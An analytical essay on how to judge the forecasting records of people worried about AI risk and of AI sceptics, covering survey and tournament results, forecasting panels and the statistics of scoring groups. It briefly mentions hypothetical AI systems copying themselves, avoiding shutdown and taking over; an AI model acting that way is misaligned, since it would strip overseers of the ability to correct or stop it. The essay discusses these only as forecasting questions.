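These are good forecasts of benchmark scores in a year when the scores rose a lot, but some entrants had help. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) explains that the survey stayed open until 20 January and that OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. o3 raised the FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%, so anyone who answered after the announcement had less left to predict.

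The forecasts were worse on matters outside the laboratory. The median entrant got revenue wrong by almost half and expected about three times as much public concern as there was. Entrants could also give a range that they were 80% sure contained the answer. Between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it on the benchmarks, but only 58% on revenue.

Cotra graded herself in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, and was harder on her forecasts than Matthews was. She had answered the survey a week before the o3 announcement and still guessed too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. She wrote that she had "completely bombed" on revenue, where she forecast about $17 billion. She suspects that the survey's starting figure was too low and should have been about $6.4 billion. Applying her expected growth to that figure would have given roughly $24 billion, still well short of actual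 revenue.

Matthews may well be right that Cotra and Wildeford were much closer to the truth than "the rest of us", but there are no survey answers from the rest of us, or from any group of sceptics, to compare with theirs. Within the survey, entrants who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better than those who expected them later. The results therefore support trusting people like these about next year's benchmarks, but give much less support to the movement's more distinctive beliefs.

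### "Proven wrong"

In August 2025, the month OpenAI released GPT-5 to widespread disappointment, Sacks reached the opposite verdict. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints his whole statement, which is narrower than its famous first sentence. By "Doomer narratives" he meant predictions of a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. He countered that the leading models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another and models were specialising in different things. He also admitted that this could change.

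Sacks's observations count against the scenario of one runaway model, a version of which Yudkowsky had defended in 2008. But they roughly match what Christiano, who also worries about AI, had expected, and *AI 2027* had not predicted a take-off in 2025. Sacks could fairly say that one scenario put forward by some people worried about AI was looking less likely.

Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, disputed a different claim, writing that the notion of "imminent AGI" was "now effectively proven wrong". Mowshowitz (2025), in *Yes AI continues to make rapid progress*, would accept this if "imminent" meant within the next six months, or perhaps a year. But he says that almost nobody's median date for AGI had been as early as 2025. He compares Krishnan to someone who heard in 1906 that a great-power war was becoming more likely, and in 1911 declared the danger over because no war had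 come.

For *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* (MIT Technology Review), the journalist Garrison Lovely interviewed 20 people who study AI safety or campaign for it. Kokotajlo called the two officials' posts "deranged and/or dishonest". Most of the others had moved their dates back slightly in response to the year's events. "Thank God we have more time," said the researcher Jeffrey Ladish. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thought the bigger change was that most estimates had fallen from many decades to between a few years and 20. She said that even AGI within 30 years would justify a lot more work.

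Forecasters should move a date back after slow progress, but someone who does it every year deserves suspicion. A critic makes this point in *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, noting that the forecasting site Metaculus moved its date for AGI from 2030 to 2033 during 2025. The critic suggests treating repeated delays as a reason to rethink from the beginning.

The dates have since moved the other way. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), many people revised their timelines in response. Krishnan's verdict of "proven wrong" was premature, although the people who expect AGI soon have not yet been proved right.

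### Marcus's charge

Gary Marcus makes a different complaint in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. He argues that the loudest warners did harm by announcing that world-changing AI was close, because this gave the AI companies free publicity. In his account, investors made the companies rich, and governments came to want the technology badly. He thinks this helps explain why Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, pressed Anthropic so hard to allow military uses it had refused. Marcus himself wants more work on AI safety, and he fears that nobody will listen when real AGI arrives. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, had already accused the whole coalition of speeding up what it wanted to slow down.

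This charge is about consequences, and it fits a movement better than a charge of inaccuracy does, because people who campaign together share some responsibility for what the campaign does, even if they disagree about dates. But an accurate warning can also have terrible effects, so the charge doesn't establish that anyone forecast badly. It is also hard to prove, because investors and generals can see for themselves what the models do and may have been responding to that. Marcus says only that things might have gone differently without the hype.

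He supports the claim of inaccuracy by quoting the writer Casey Mock, who says the movement's predictions have been "nearly without exception, wrong". The 2025 survey contradicts that. Mock's claim that the movement fails to anticipate politics is better supported. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote an essay imagining each year up to 2026. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) calls its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but says that those about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo has conceded. The grader in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* gave the essay an average of 1.43 out of 2 for correctness and also had the impression that it did better on technical claims.

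Marcus's own doubts need the same check. In mid-2025 he saw no evidence that AI could outcompete human scientists except in menial work. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, in November 2026. Marcus was right that 2025 models made silly mistakes, but those mistakes were a poor guide to what later models would do.

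### What the concerned agreed on

Matthews, Sacks, Krishnan and Mock each judge a movement, but by different claims. Before crediting or blaming the members as a group, a critic has to find a claim that most of them accepted when they made their forecasts. The concerned camp's case combines at least four claims, and events up to late 2026 provide much more evidence about some than about others.

**AI will matter greatly.** The people Matthews met in 2015 believed this, many outsiders rejected it, and events have strongly supported it. This belief is the movement's best claim to collective credit, but it no longer separates the camps because many sceptics now share it.

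**It will come soon.** There was never one predicted date. Russell's case for concern doesn't depend on a date, and Cotra's 2020 median was about 2050. By the end of 2024, half the survey's entrants expected machines that could do every job by 2030, so a failure to arrive by then would count against about half of them. Progress since has been fast, but not always as fast as the boldest forecasters expected. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that the length of coding task AI can complete 80% of the time grew at 0.66 times the pace in the graph published with *AI 2027*. That graph contained an error, and growth was 1.04 times the pace in the corrected model.

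**It will be hard to control.** Events provide only indirect evidence about this claim, because it is mainly about systems more capable than people. GPT-4 understood ordinary instructions, which was mildly encouraging, though Yudkowsky and Soares denied that this addressed the main difficulty. A weak system's good behaviour may not last in a stronger one, and its bad behaviour may be fixable. Neither the proof of the Riemann hypothesis nor the disappointment over GPT-5 settles whether people can control future systems.

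Most people concerned about AI never said without qualification that it will kill everyone. Three-quarters of the survey's entrants gave catastrophe more than a 10% chance, which is a warning about a risk. In January 2026 Cotra complained in Planned Obsolescence that some people treat "doomers" as if they all predict certain and almost immediate death. She put the chance of an unrecoverable loss of control by the end of that year at 0.5%.

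Survival so far is therefore weak evidence against the fear of extinction. Suppose that in 2015 someone gave AI a 20% chance of wiping out humanity this century, and thought that a twentieth of that risk fell before the end of 2026. By Bayes' theorem, reaching that date safely should lower the 20% to about 19%. If the person had placed half the risk before that date, the estimate should drop to about 11%. Forecasts that name early dates can be tested better. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic, as warning that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". According to Mowshowitz, Christiano said in November 2026 that AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. If no takeover has happened by the end of 2027, that should count against Christiano's judgement of how close the danger was, though how much depends on the probability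 he gave it.

Being right about the first proposition lends some support to the last. A reader in 2015 might have given a 50% chance that AI would become enormously powerful, a 40% chance that people would then fail to control it, and a 25% chance that such a failure would kill everyone. Multiplying these gives a 5% chance of extinction. If the reader is now sure of the first step, the chance doubles to 10%. It would rise further only if one of the other two numbers rose, and nothing Matthews describes bears directly on those.

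He might reply that people who foresaw the power of AI have earned more trust about its dangers, and they have earned a little. But the movement's good short-term forecasts came largely from extrapolating benchmark trends, and skill at that may not carry over to its beliefs about control, which come from arguments about how advanced systems would pursue goals.

### What the sceptics agreed on

The same test applies to a critic who says "the sceptics keep failing". Marcus and Zitron doubted the models' abilities, and the progress of 2026 is strong evidence against the belief that those abilities had stopped improving, but it doesn't refute everything either of them said. According to Mowshowitz, Marcus expected AGI in 8 to 15 years, which many people would call soon, and it is too early to judge that forecast.

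Other sceptics never made a claim about a ceiling. The linguist Emily Bender, for example, objects to the category of AI itself. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies and that grouping a protein-folding program with a chatbot is a marketing device. Neither a new theorem from a chatbot nor a crash in AI shares would show whether she is right.

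The difference matters most for the people who call AI a "normal technology". Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, say that advanced AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They doubt that society will change as fast, because organisations, professions and laws adapt slowly. In medicine, for example, they say AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years.

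So the proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't count against Narayanan and Kapoor. They were equally strict when events seemed to favour them. When GPT-5's disappointing performance won readers over to their thesis, they told those readers that they might not have understood it. Evidence against the thesis would have to come from outside the laboratory, such as economic growth of 30% a year, a forecast Matthews is still extremely sceptical of. The three AI companies' revenue grew about 4.8-fold in 2025, which is a small warning for the thesis, but businesses can buy a technology long before they reorganise around it.

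Kapoor and colleagues also chart the debate on two axes instead of dividing it into the usual two camps. One axis shows how seriously people take AI's potential, and the other how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects. Many heads of AI companies share a corner of the chart with some of the industry's fiercest critics, because both expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles. People who want to protect existing institutions from disruption are in the opposite corner. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves in a third, where both the potential and the obstacles are large. Some people are still hard to place. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030, but has spent a year and a half arguing that today's models are less useful at work because they can't learn as people do.

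"Normal technology" has opponents among AI's critics too, as the title of Watters (2026), *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, shows. It would be unfair to blame Narayanan and Kapoor for Watters's errors, or Watters for theirs, just because none of them fears a superintelligence.

Kapoor and colleagues do make one claim about capabilities, that AI does far worse on open-ended work than on tasks whose results are easy to check. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected every paper. They plan to repeat the test as models improve. If reviewers start accepting the papers while hospitals and courts change as slowly as before, the gap they describe in AI's abilities will have closed, but their forecast of slow social change will still stand.

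## Does belonging to a camp predict accuracy?

Scoring a camp is useful only if its members forecast better or worse than other people by more than luck would explain. Matthews assumed such a difference when he decided to trust a whole community more. Tetlock's early research gives some reason to doubt it, because good forecasters of world politics did not cluster by school of thought. But Matthews had no comparison group, and Tetlock's experts were forecasting elections and economies, not AI. A proper test for AI needs people from both camps to put probabilities on the same questions before anyone knows the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock works with, has run several studies that come close to this.

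### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The first was a tournament that ran from June to October 2022 and ended a month before the release of ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 experts, though other accounts reverse the two figures. The participants answered 172 questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and other threats, some due within a few years and others in 2100. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that helped other people forecast better.

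*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) examined whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. It reports that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views.

The organisers also wanted to know whether accuracy on short-term questions was linked to any particular long-term view. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the scores. AI had surprised nearly everyone. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

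| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were less wrong on all four outcomes, giving each one between about two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the outcomes had been independent, the experts' probabilities would have made the whole set about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters' did. But the same rapid progress in AI lay behind all four, so the experts probably deserve credit for a factor much closer to the two-to-four range than to 65.

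The superforecasters came closer on climate technology. Their median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, whereas the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Perhaps specialists expect rapid progress in their own fields, which made the AI experts more accurate and the climate experts less so. There are too few questions to establish this, but it would explain how the experts could do better on AI benchmarks without being better forecasters in general.

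Across all 38 questions, the groups of participants were about equally accurate. The most accurate group was only 0.18 standard deviations ahead of the least accurate, a difference that chance could explain. That is roughly the gap between the median person and someone who beats 57% of people. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, so the test could detect poor forecasting.

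It was less good at distinguishing more accurate participants from less accurate ones. Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The institute attributes this to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't occur or things that change slowly. Someone can do well on such questions without any special insight, so the groups may have scored similarly partly because many questions were easy.

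The result most relevant to attribution compares people by their beliefs instead of their profession. The institute checked whether participants with better short-run scores gave higher or lower estimates of the long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. With 169 people, a measured correlation will usually fall within about 0.15 of the true one, and luck in the short-run scores biases it towards zero, so the analysis could have missed a weak link. A strong link, which people assume when they say that "the doomers" or "the sceptics" are always wrong, should have been visible on these questions.

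Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI made particularly extreme long-range forecasts, but not particularly extreme short-range ones. Karger and colleagues suggest that people search more freely for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk that events will soon embarrass them. The pattern may also have arisen without bias, since someone who fears systems far more capable than people has no reason to expect anything extreme within two years. The same people also overestimated how much long-range risk from AI other participants would see. That mistake is harder to explain without bias, because it was about what people already believed.

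### Why experts and superforecasters are not the two camps

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one group in the tournament had expertise in a field relevant to existential risk, and the other had a record of accurate short-term forecasts. The organisers did not sort participants by whether they worried about AI, though many readers thought they had. The first group could include a nuclear weapons specialist with no opinion about AI, and the second could include a superforecaster who was very worried about it.

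The experts were more worried about AI on average, so the two divisions overlap somewhat. But a small gap between professions could hide a larger gap between camps. Suppose that accuracy depended only on a forecaster's camp. Then

gap between professions = (share of experts who are concerned − share of superforecasters who are concerned) × gap between camps

If 60% of the experts and 30% of the superforecasters were concerned, a gap in accuracy of 0.6 standard deviations between the camps would produce a gap of only 0.18 between the professions. These shares are invented, and the near-zero correlations between accuracy and risk estimates make such a large gap between the camps unlikely. Still, a critic can't use the professions as a stand-in for the camps. Superforecasters' years of practice with probabilities may also have cancelled out a disadvantage in their views about AI.

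The concerned camp can't take credit for the experts' better results on the AI benchmarks, because how fast people expect AI to progress is separate from how dangerous they expect it to be. Accelerationists expect rapid progress and little danger, while someone else may expect slow progress that eventually leads to great danger.

The 2025 survey of AI progress allows a comparison of entrants by when they expected human-level machines. On the benchmark questions, Epoch AI gives a mean score of −0.014 for those who expected them by 2030 and 0.059 for the rest. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally skilled, a gap at least this large would still occur about two times in five. Most entrants thought AI might be catastrophic, so the survey mainly compares people within the concerned camp.

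### Twenty-two people sorted by their views

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller study that did sort people by their views. The resulting report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describes eight weeks of discussion between 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The concerned participants were all domain experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in effective altruism. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts.

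They disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover, such as a population below one million for at least a million years. At the start, the median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 0.10%. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

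Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the problem. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. They also agreed about much of the future. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90% that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned gave 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics put the chance of some severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including very low human well-being, at 30%, not far below the concerned group's 40%.

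The participants also looked for "cruxes", which are questions with answers due soon, usually by 2030, that would change their minds about the catastrophe. There is a limit to how much anyone can expect a crux to do. A consistent person's present estimate must equal the average of their possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each one is. The institute gives the example of a concerned person who puts the catastrophe at 25% and gives some event a 20% chance. If the event happens, the estimate falls to 6.2%. If it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. The weighted average is

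0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

So the larger change of mind is also the less likely one. In the matching example, a sceptic who starts at 1% would move to 3.37% if the crux event happened and to 0.41% if it didn't.

The best crux that worked for both groups was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find by 2030 that an AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics doubted long theoretical arguments but said they would take a real demonstration seriously, and the concerned would be reassured if years passed without one. For the median pair of participants, learning the answer should shrink the gap between them from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

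This makes it hard to settle the argument between the camps with track records. The topics people usually argue about, such as AI's near-term economic effects and its progress on many capabilities, were not strong cruxes. If a concerned person gives an event 50% and a sceptic gives it 40%, and it happens, the concerned person's forecast made it only 1.25 times as likely as the sceptic's did. A critic could score both camps on dozens of such questions and learn very little about which is right about 2100.

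The two groups can't represent their camps, because the organisers chose them for how strongly they disagreed. In the comments on the study, a superforecaster who had not taken part wrote that it is a bad sign for an argument when it fails to persuade careful people with good records. Another commenter replied that the organisers had picked these people because they were sceptical. That weakens the first point considerably, since people who have already rejected an argument are the least likely to accept it on a second hearing. It doesn't remove the point entirely, because 80 hours of study could still have persuaded them and didn't. The second commenter also said that several concerned participants had geopolitical forecasting records as good as the superforecasters' or better. If so, past accuracy didn't cleanly separate even these two groups.

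One crux was whether participants' peers would have changed their minds by 2030. Participants in both groups said they would learn a lot from this. The institute's best guess is that they trust these peers to notice new information. That is a reasonable way to learn, but it also means that a camp's members will tend to revise their forecasts together, so the camp makes fewer independent forecasts than it has members.

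Most of the questions in this study resolve in 2030, as do more from the 2022 tournament. One of those asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. On a logarithmic score, where lower is better, the superforecasters will get 4.6 and the experts 2.4 if Bostrom affirms it, or 0.01 and 0.09 if he doesn't. The superforecasters would therefore lose by much more than they could win by.

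### The expert panel since 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute now also collects forecasts every month through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in the summer of 2025. LEAP puts the same questions to AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, superforecasters and members of the public. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports few differences between the experts' forecasts and the superforecasters', and no systematic differences between professions.

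Many of the panel's early forecasts were too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports median expert forecasts of 14% for 2026 and 33% for 2030 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. In the spring of 2026, the panel forecast the length of the longest software task that AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

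Benjamin Todd, a panel member who argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, compared the groups informally in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts did better but still expected too little. Superforecasters, for instance, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion by July. The heads of AI companies were the main group that overestimated progress, and they did so only slightly.

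Todd also graded his own forecasts. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more than most of the panel expected, but it reached 94% by September. Three of his five panel forecasts were within his stated ranges, and the other two were much too low.

This tally is useful, but Todd is judging a debate in which he took a side, and many of the forecasts he used were for the end of 2026, which was still two months away when he wrote. A year-end forecast can be shown to be too low as soon as the result passes it, but can't be shown to be too high until the year ends, so early grading finds underestimates first. For example, Todd admits that his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may be too high, but this couldn't yet be confirmed. The results on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro are too far above the forecasts for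 early grading to explain the gap, but it could affect the ranking of the groups.

Nearly every group shared the largest misses. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematics problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. AI seems to have solved one such problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem, followed in November. LEAP's experts were more hopeful, giving a median probability of 60% that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). When almost every group misses in the same direction, the differences between groups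 can be small compared with their shared error, and a critic who grades only one camp will mistake that error for the camp's own.

A group's views can change faster than its reputation. In 2022, superforecasters thought rapid AI progress less likely than experts did. By the spring of 2026, their median date for AGI was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050, and they expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks by 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts. Over the previous nine months, their average rating of AI's impact by 2040 had risen by 0.39 on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.20 among the experts. Discounting superforecasters for expecting slower progress than experts is therefore out of date.

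### How the method changes a group's score

Even when everyone agrees on the forecasts and the outcomes, a group can have several different scores. Suppose that five members of a camp forecast the same event, and it happens:

| Forecast | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

An admirer of the camp can quote its best member's score, 0.01, and an opponent can quote its worst member's, 0.81. It is fairer to use an average, either the mean of the five scores, which is 0.33, or the score of the five members' average forecast of 50%, which is 0.25.

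The averaged forecast did better than the average member, and this is no accident. Let fᵢ be member i's forecast, f̄ the average of all the forecasts, and o the outcome. Each member's error splits into two parts:

fᵢ − o = (fᵢ − f̄) + (f̄ − o)

Squaring both sides gives

(fᵢ − o)² = (fᵢ − f̄)² + 2(fᵢ − f̄)(f̄ − o) + (f̄ − o)²

Now average this over all the members. The left side becomes the members' average Brier score. The first term on the right becomes the variance of their forecasts. The middle term disappears, because the differences between the members' forecasts and their average always add up to zero. The last term is the averaged forecast's own score and is the same for everyone. Rearranging,

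averaged forecast's score = members' average score − variance of their forecasts

In the example, the forecasts differ from 50% by 40, 20, 0, 20 and 40 percentage points, so their variance is 0.08. Subtracting this from 0.33 gives 0.25.

The improvement comes from disagreement alone, so five people who picked their forecasts at random would get it too. On a single question, the averaged forecast can't score worse than the members do on average, but it can easily score worse than some of their individual forecasts, as it does here with the two highest.

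This can reverse a comparison between camps. If all five members of a rival camp said 45%, each would score 0.30, and so would their averaged forecast, because they have no disagreement to cancel out. The rival camp would do better on members' average score (0.30 against 0.33) but worse on the averaged forecast (0.30 against 0.25). Both comparisons are correct, so a partisan can publish whichever one favours their camp.

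Tetlock's hedgehogs show the same effect in real data. According to Collins, the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, while the average of the foxes' forecasts beat about 70% of individual foxes. Hedgehogs gained more from averaging because they made more extreme errors in opposite directions. As a result, the two groups' averaged forecasts were about equally accurate, even though individual foxes forecast better than individual hedgehogs.

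In the 2022 tournament, taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual performance, more than five times the largest gap between the tournament's groups. (The identity above is exact only for the mean, but a median also limits the effect of extreme forecasts.) A critic who compared one camp's combined forecast with individual members of the other would therefore almost certainly see a large apparent difference in skill, even if the camps were equally skilled.

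The right score depends on how someone uses a camp's forecasts. Someone who reads one commentator from the camp needs to know how accurate individual members are. A government department that surveys 40 members and combines their answers should look at the record of the combined forecast. The accurate median forecasts in the 2025 survey of AI progress are therefore weaker evidence about a typical entrant than they seem.

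### How much one member's record says about another

Partial pooling is a standard statistical method for deciding how far to judge people by their group. It moves the estimate for each person towards the group's average, and moves it further the more alike the group's members are. This is a compromise between judging people only by their own results, which ignores anything members have in common, and treating the group as a single forecaster, which ignores their differences.

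Suppose again that a forecaster's skill has a part C that comes from the camp and a part D that is personal, and that luck also affects the score. Let r be the share of the spread in scores that reflects skill instead of luck, and s the share of the spread in skill that lies between camps. If a member scores some distance L above the overall average, the best estimates are

member's own skill: r × L above average

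a colleague's skill: s × r × L above average

The colleague shares the member's C but not the member's D or luck, so only the fraction s of the member's expected advantage that comes from C carries over to the colleague.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a tenth of the variance in skill lies between camps. One member's record should then move the estimate for another member of the same camp a tenth as far as it moves the estimate for that member. The year-to-year correlation in the Good Judgment Project was 0.65, so a member who scores two standard deviations above average should score about 1.3 above average next time. The estimate for a colleague with no record would rise by 0.13 standard deviations, enough to move an average forecaster from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. The same arithmetic applies to failures, so on these numbers Zitron's misses would barely lower the estimate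 for another sceptic.

Records from many members are much better evidence about the camp. If n members have made their forecasts independently, a stranger from the same camp should get this fraction of their average lead:

s / (s + (1/r − s)/n)

If s is 0.1 and r is 0.65, the fraction is about 0.07 for one member, 0.41 for ten and 0.78 for fifty. Copying among members reduces n. Even knowing the camp's average exactly would leave nine-tenths of the variance in skill unexplained, and a long record of the stranger's own forecasts would soon outweigh that average.

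A tenth may also be too high. If the two camps are equally large, it implies that their average skill differs by about 0.63 standard deviations. The largest gap between groups in the 2022 tournament was 0.18, which for two equal groups would account for only 0.18²/4, or 0.8%, of the variance in scores. The share of the variance in skill would be somewhat larger, because luck adds to the variance in scores, but still only 1.6% if half of that variance were luck. However, the tournament's groups were not the camps, and the gap could be wider on AI questions alone.

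To measure s properly, researchers would have to ask many people how dangerous they think AI is, sort them into camps by their answers, and have them all forecast the same events. They would need enough questions, over enough time, to separate skill from luck. They could then calculate the variance between the camps' average scores, subtract the amount that luck and the limited number of people would produce alone, and divide by the total variance in skill.

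LEAP could supply much of this. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to continue it through 2028, to track accuracy, and to look for "schools of thought" among the panellists. In the breakdown published so far, Murphy and colleagues found that about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. This describes how much opinions vary, but it gives no value for s, because two people can disagree completely and still be equally good forecasters over a hundred questions.

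There is also no reason to expect s to be the same for every subject. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026), a member of the community that forecasts AI, says the community's record is much better on capabilities than on politics, the economy or culture. Nardo attributes the successes on capabilities largely to taking straight lines on graphs seriously when they led to conclusions that sounded like science fiction. People who learned that habit from one another may well share some skill at forecasting benchmarks, so a colleague's record would be a useful clue there. Elections and treaties offer few such trends to extend, so one member's good record on benchmarks is little reason to trust another member's forecasts of what governments will do.

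## Who may stand for a movement: prominent voices and fringe voices

Nobody has yet measured how much the two camps differ in skill, and most people wouldn't look up the figure if it existed. They judge a camp by the members they have heard of. In the invented case of Joan Pell, the columnist did this by writing that "the doomers predicted mass unemployment". Pell did make that forecast, and it failed, but the columnist was wrong to let her stand for the whole camp.

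### The weak man

A straw man is a distorted version of an opponent's argument that a critic attacks because it is easier to defeat than the real one. In *Two Forms of the Straw Man*, Talisse and Aikin (2006) described a version of the fallacy that needs no distortion. As *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (2008) summarises it, the critic selects a relatively weak opponent, and so misrepresents how strong the opposition is in general. People now call that opponent a weak man.

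*Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014) describes a three-step manoeuvre in which a critic picks the weakest argument that the other side actually makes, defeats it, and then draws a larger conclusion about the other side. Only the last step is a mistake. Refuting a bad argument can be useful, especially if many people believe it. Luu's review of Zitron stops after the second step and doesn't treat Zitron's errors as evidence against other critics of AI.

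Scott Alexander popularised the idea on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex. *Weak Men Are Superweapons* (2014) explains why a weak man does damage even when nobody claims that he is typical. People picture a category through its central examples, which is why a sparrow seems more like a bird than an ostrich does. Someone who keeps hearing about the Westboro Baptist Church, an American congregation that pickets funerals, will gradually come to associate it with religion. Careful wording doesn't help much, because even "I dislike believers who picket funerals", which is literally about a handful of people, brings them to mind. Alexander adds that people who have seen a bad argument for a conclusion fail will be more doubtful of a better one. A legislator who remembers Pell's failed unemployment forecast may have less patience with an unrelated argument about losing control of AI systems.

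Alexander also sees the opposite problem. If the congregation throws bricks through someone's window, that person is entitled to complain, even if the complaint makes other believers look bad. People are likewise entitled to criticise Pell. But other members of her movement then have a reason to defend her, even if they thought her figure absurd, because they expect to share the blame.

Several examples of a group's failings are not necessarily better evidence about the group than one example. Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *Cardiologists and Chinese Robbers* (2015) opens with a long list of real cardiologists accused of fraud, harassment and hiring a hitman. Alexander then admits that he knows of no evidence that cardiologists are worse than other professionals. In a population of a billion, if one person in 1,000 is a robber, a critic can name a million robbers without showing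 that robbery is unusually common there. To show that, the critic would have to compare the population's robbery rate with another group's. Similarly, a list of failed forecasts by people who worry about AI, or by people who don't, doesn't give a failure rate unless readers also know how many forecasts it was drawn from.

Admirers can make the same mistake in reverse by choosing the member who was right. Matthews did something like this when he named Cotra and Wildeford after their results were in. A related trick is to improve what a member said. *Don't Feed The Trolls* calls this the iron man, and gives the example of Eric Cantor, a Republican leader in Congress, whose side denied in a television interview that Ronald Reagan had ever raised taxes. A blogger defended Cantor by arguing that Reagan had cut taxes overall. That claim was much better, but it wasn't the one under discussion, and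 it made the interviewer look ignorant when she had been right. Some of Zitron's defenders came close to this when they said that his remark about AI video had really been about business. A grader has to score what the forecaster said, because otherwise defenders can improve any camp's record by restating its claims.

### Luck in a large group

A big enough group will contain someone with a perfect record even if nobody in it has any skill. Suppose that 1,000 people each make ten yes-or-no forecasts by tossing a coin. Each person has a chance of (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, of getting all ten right. The chance that at least one of them does so is

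1 − (1 − 1/1,024)^1,000 ≈ 0.62

There is also a 62% chance that at least one person gets all ten wrong. On average, about 11 people will get nine or ten right, and about 11 will get nine or ten wrong. An admirer could accurately profile the first group, and an opponent the second, but readers would learn nothing about the other 978 people from either profile.

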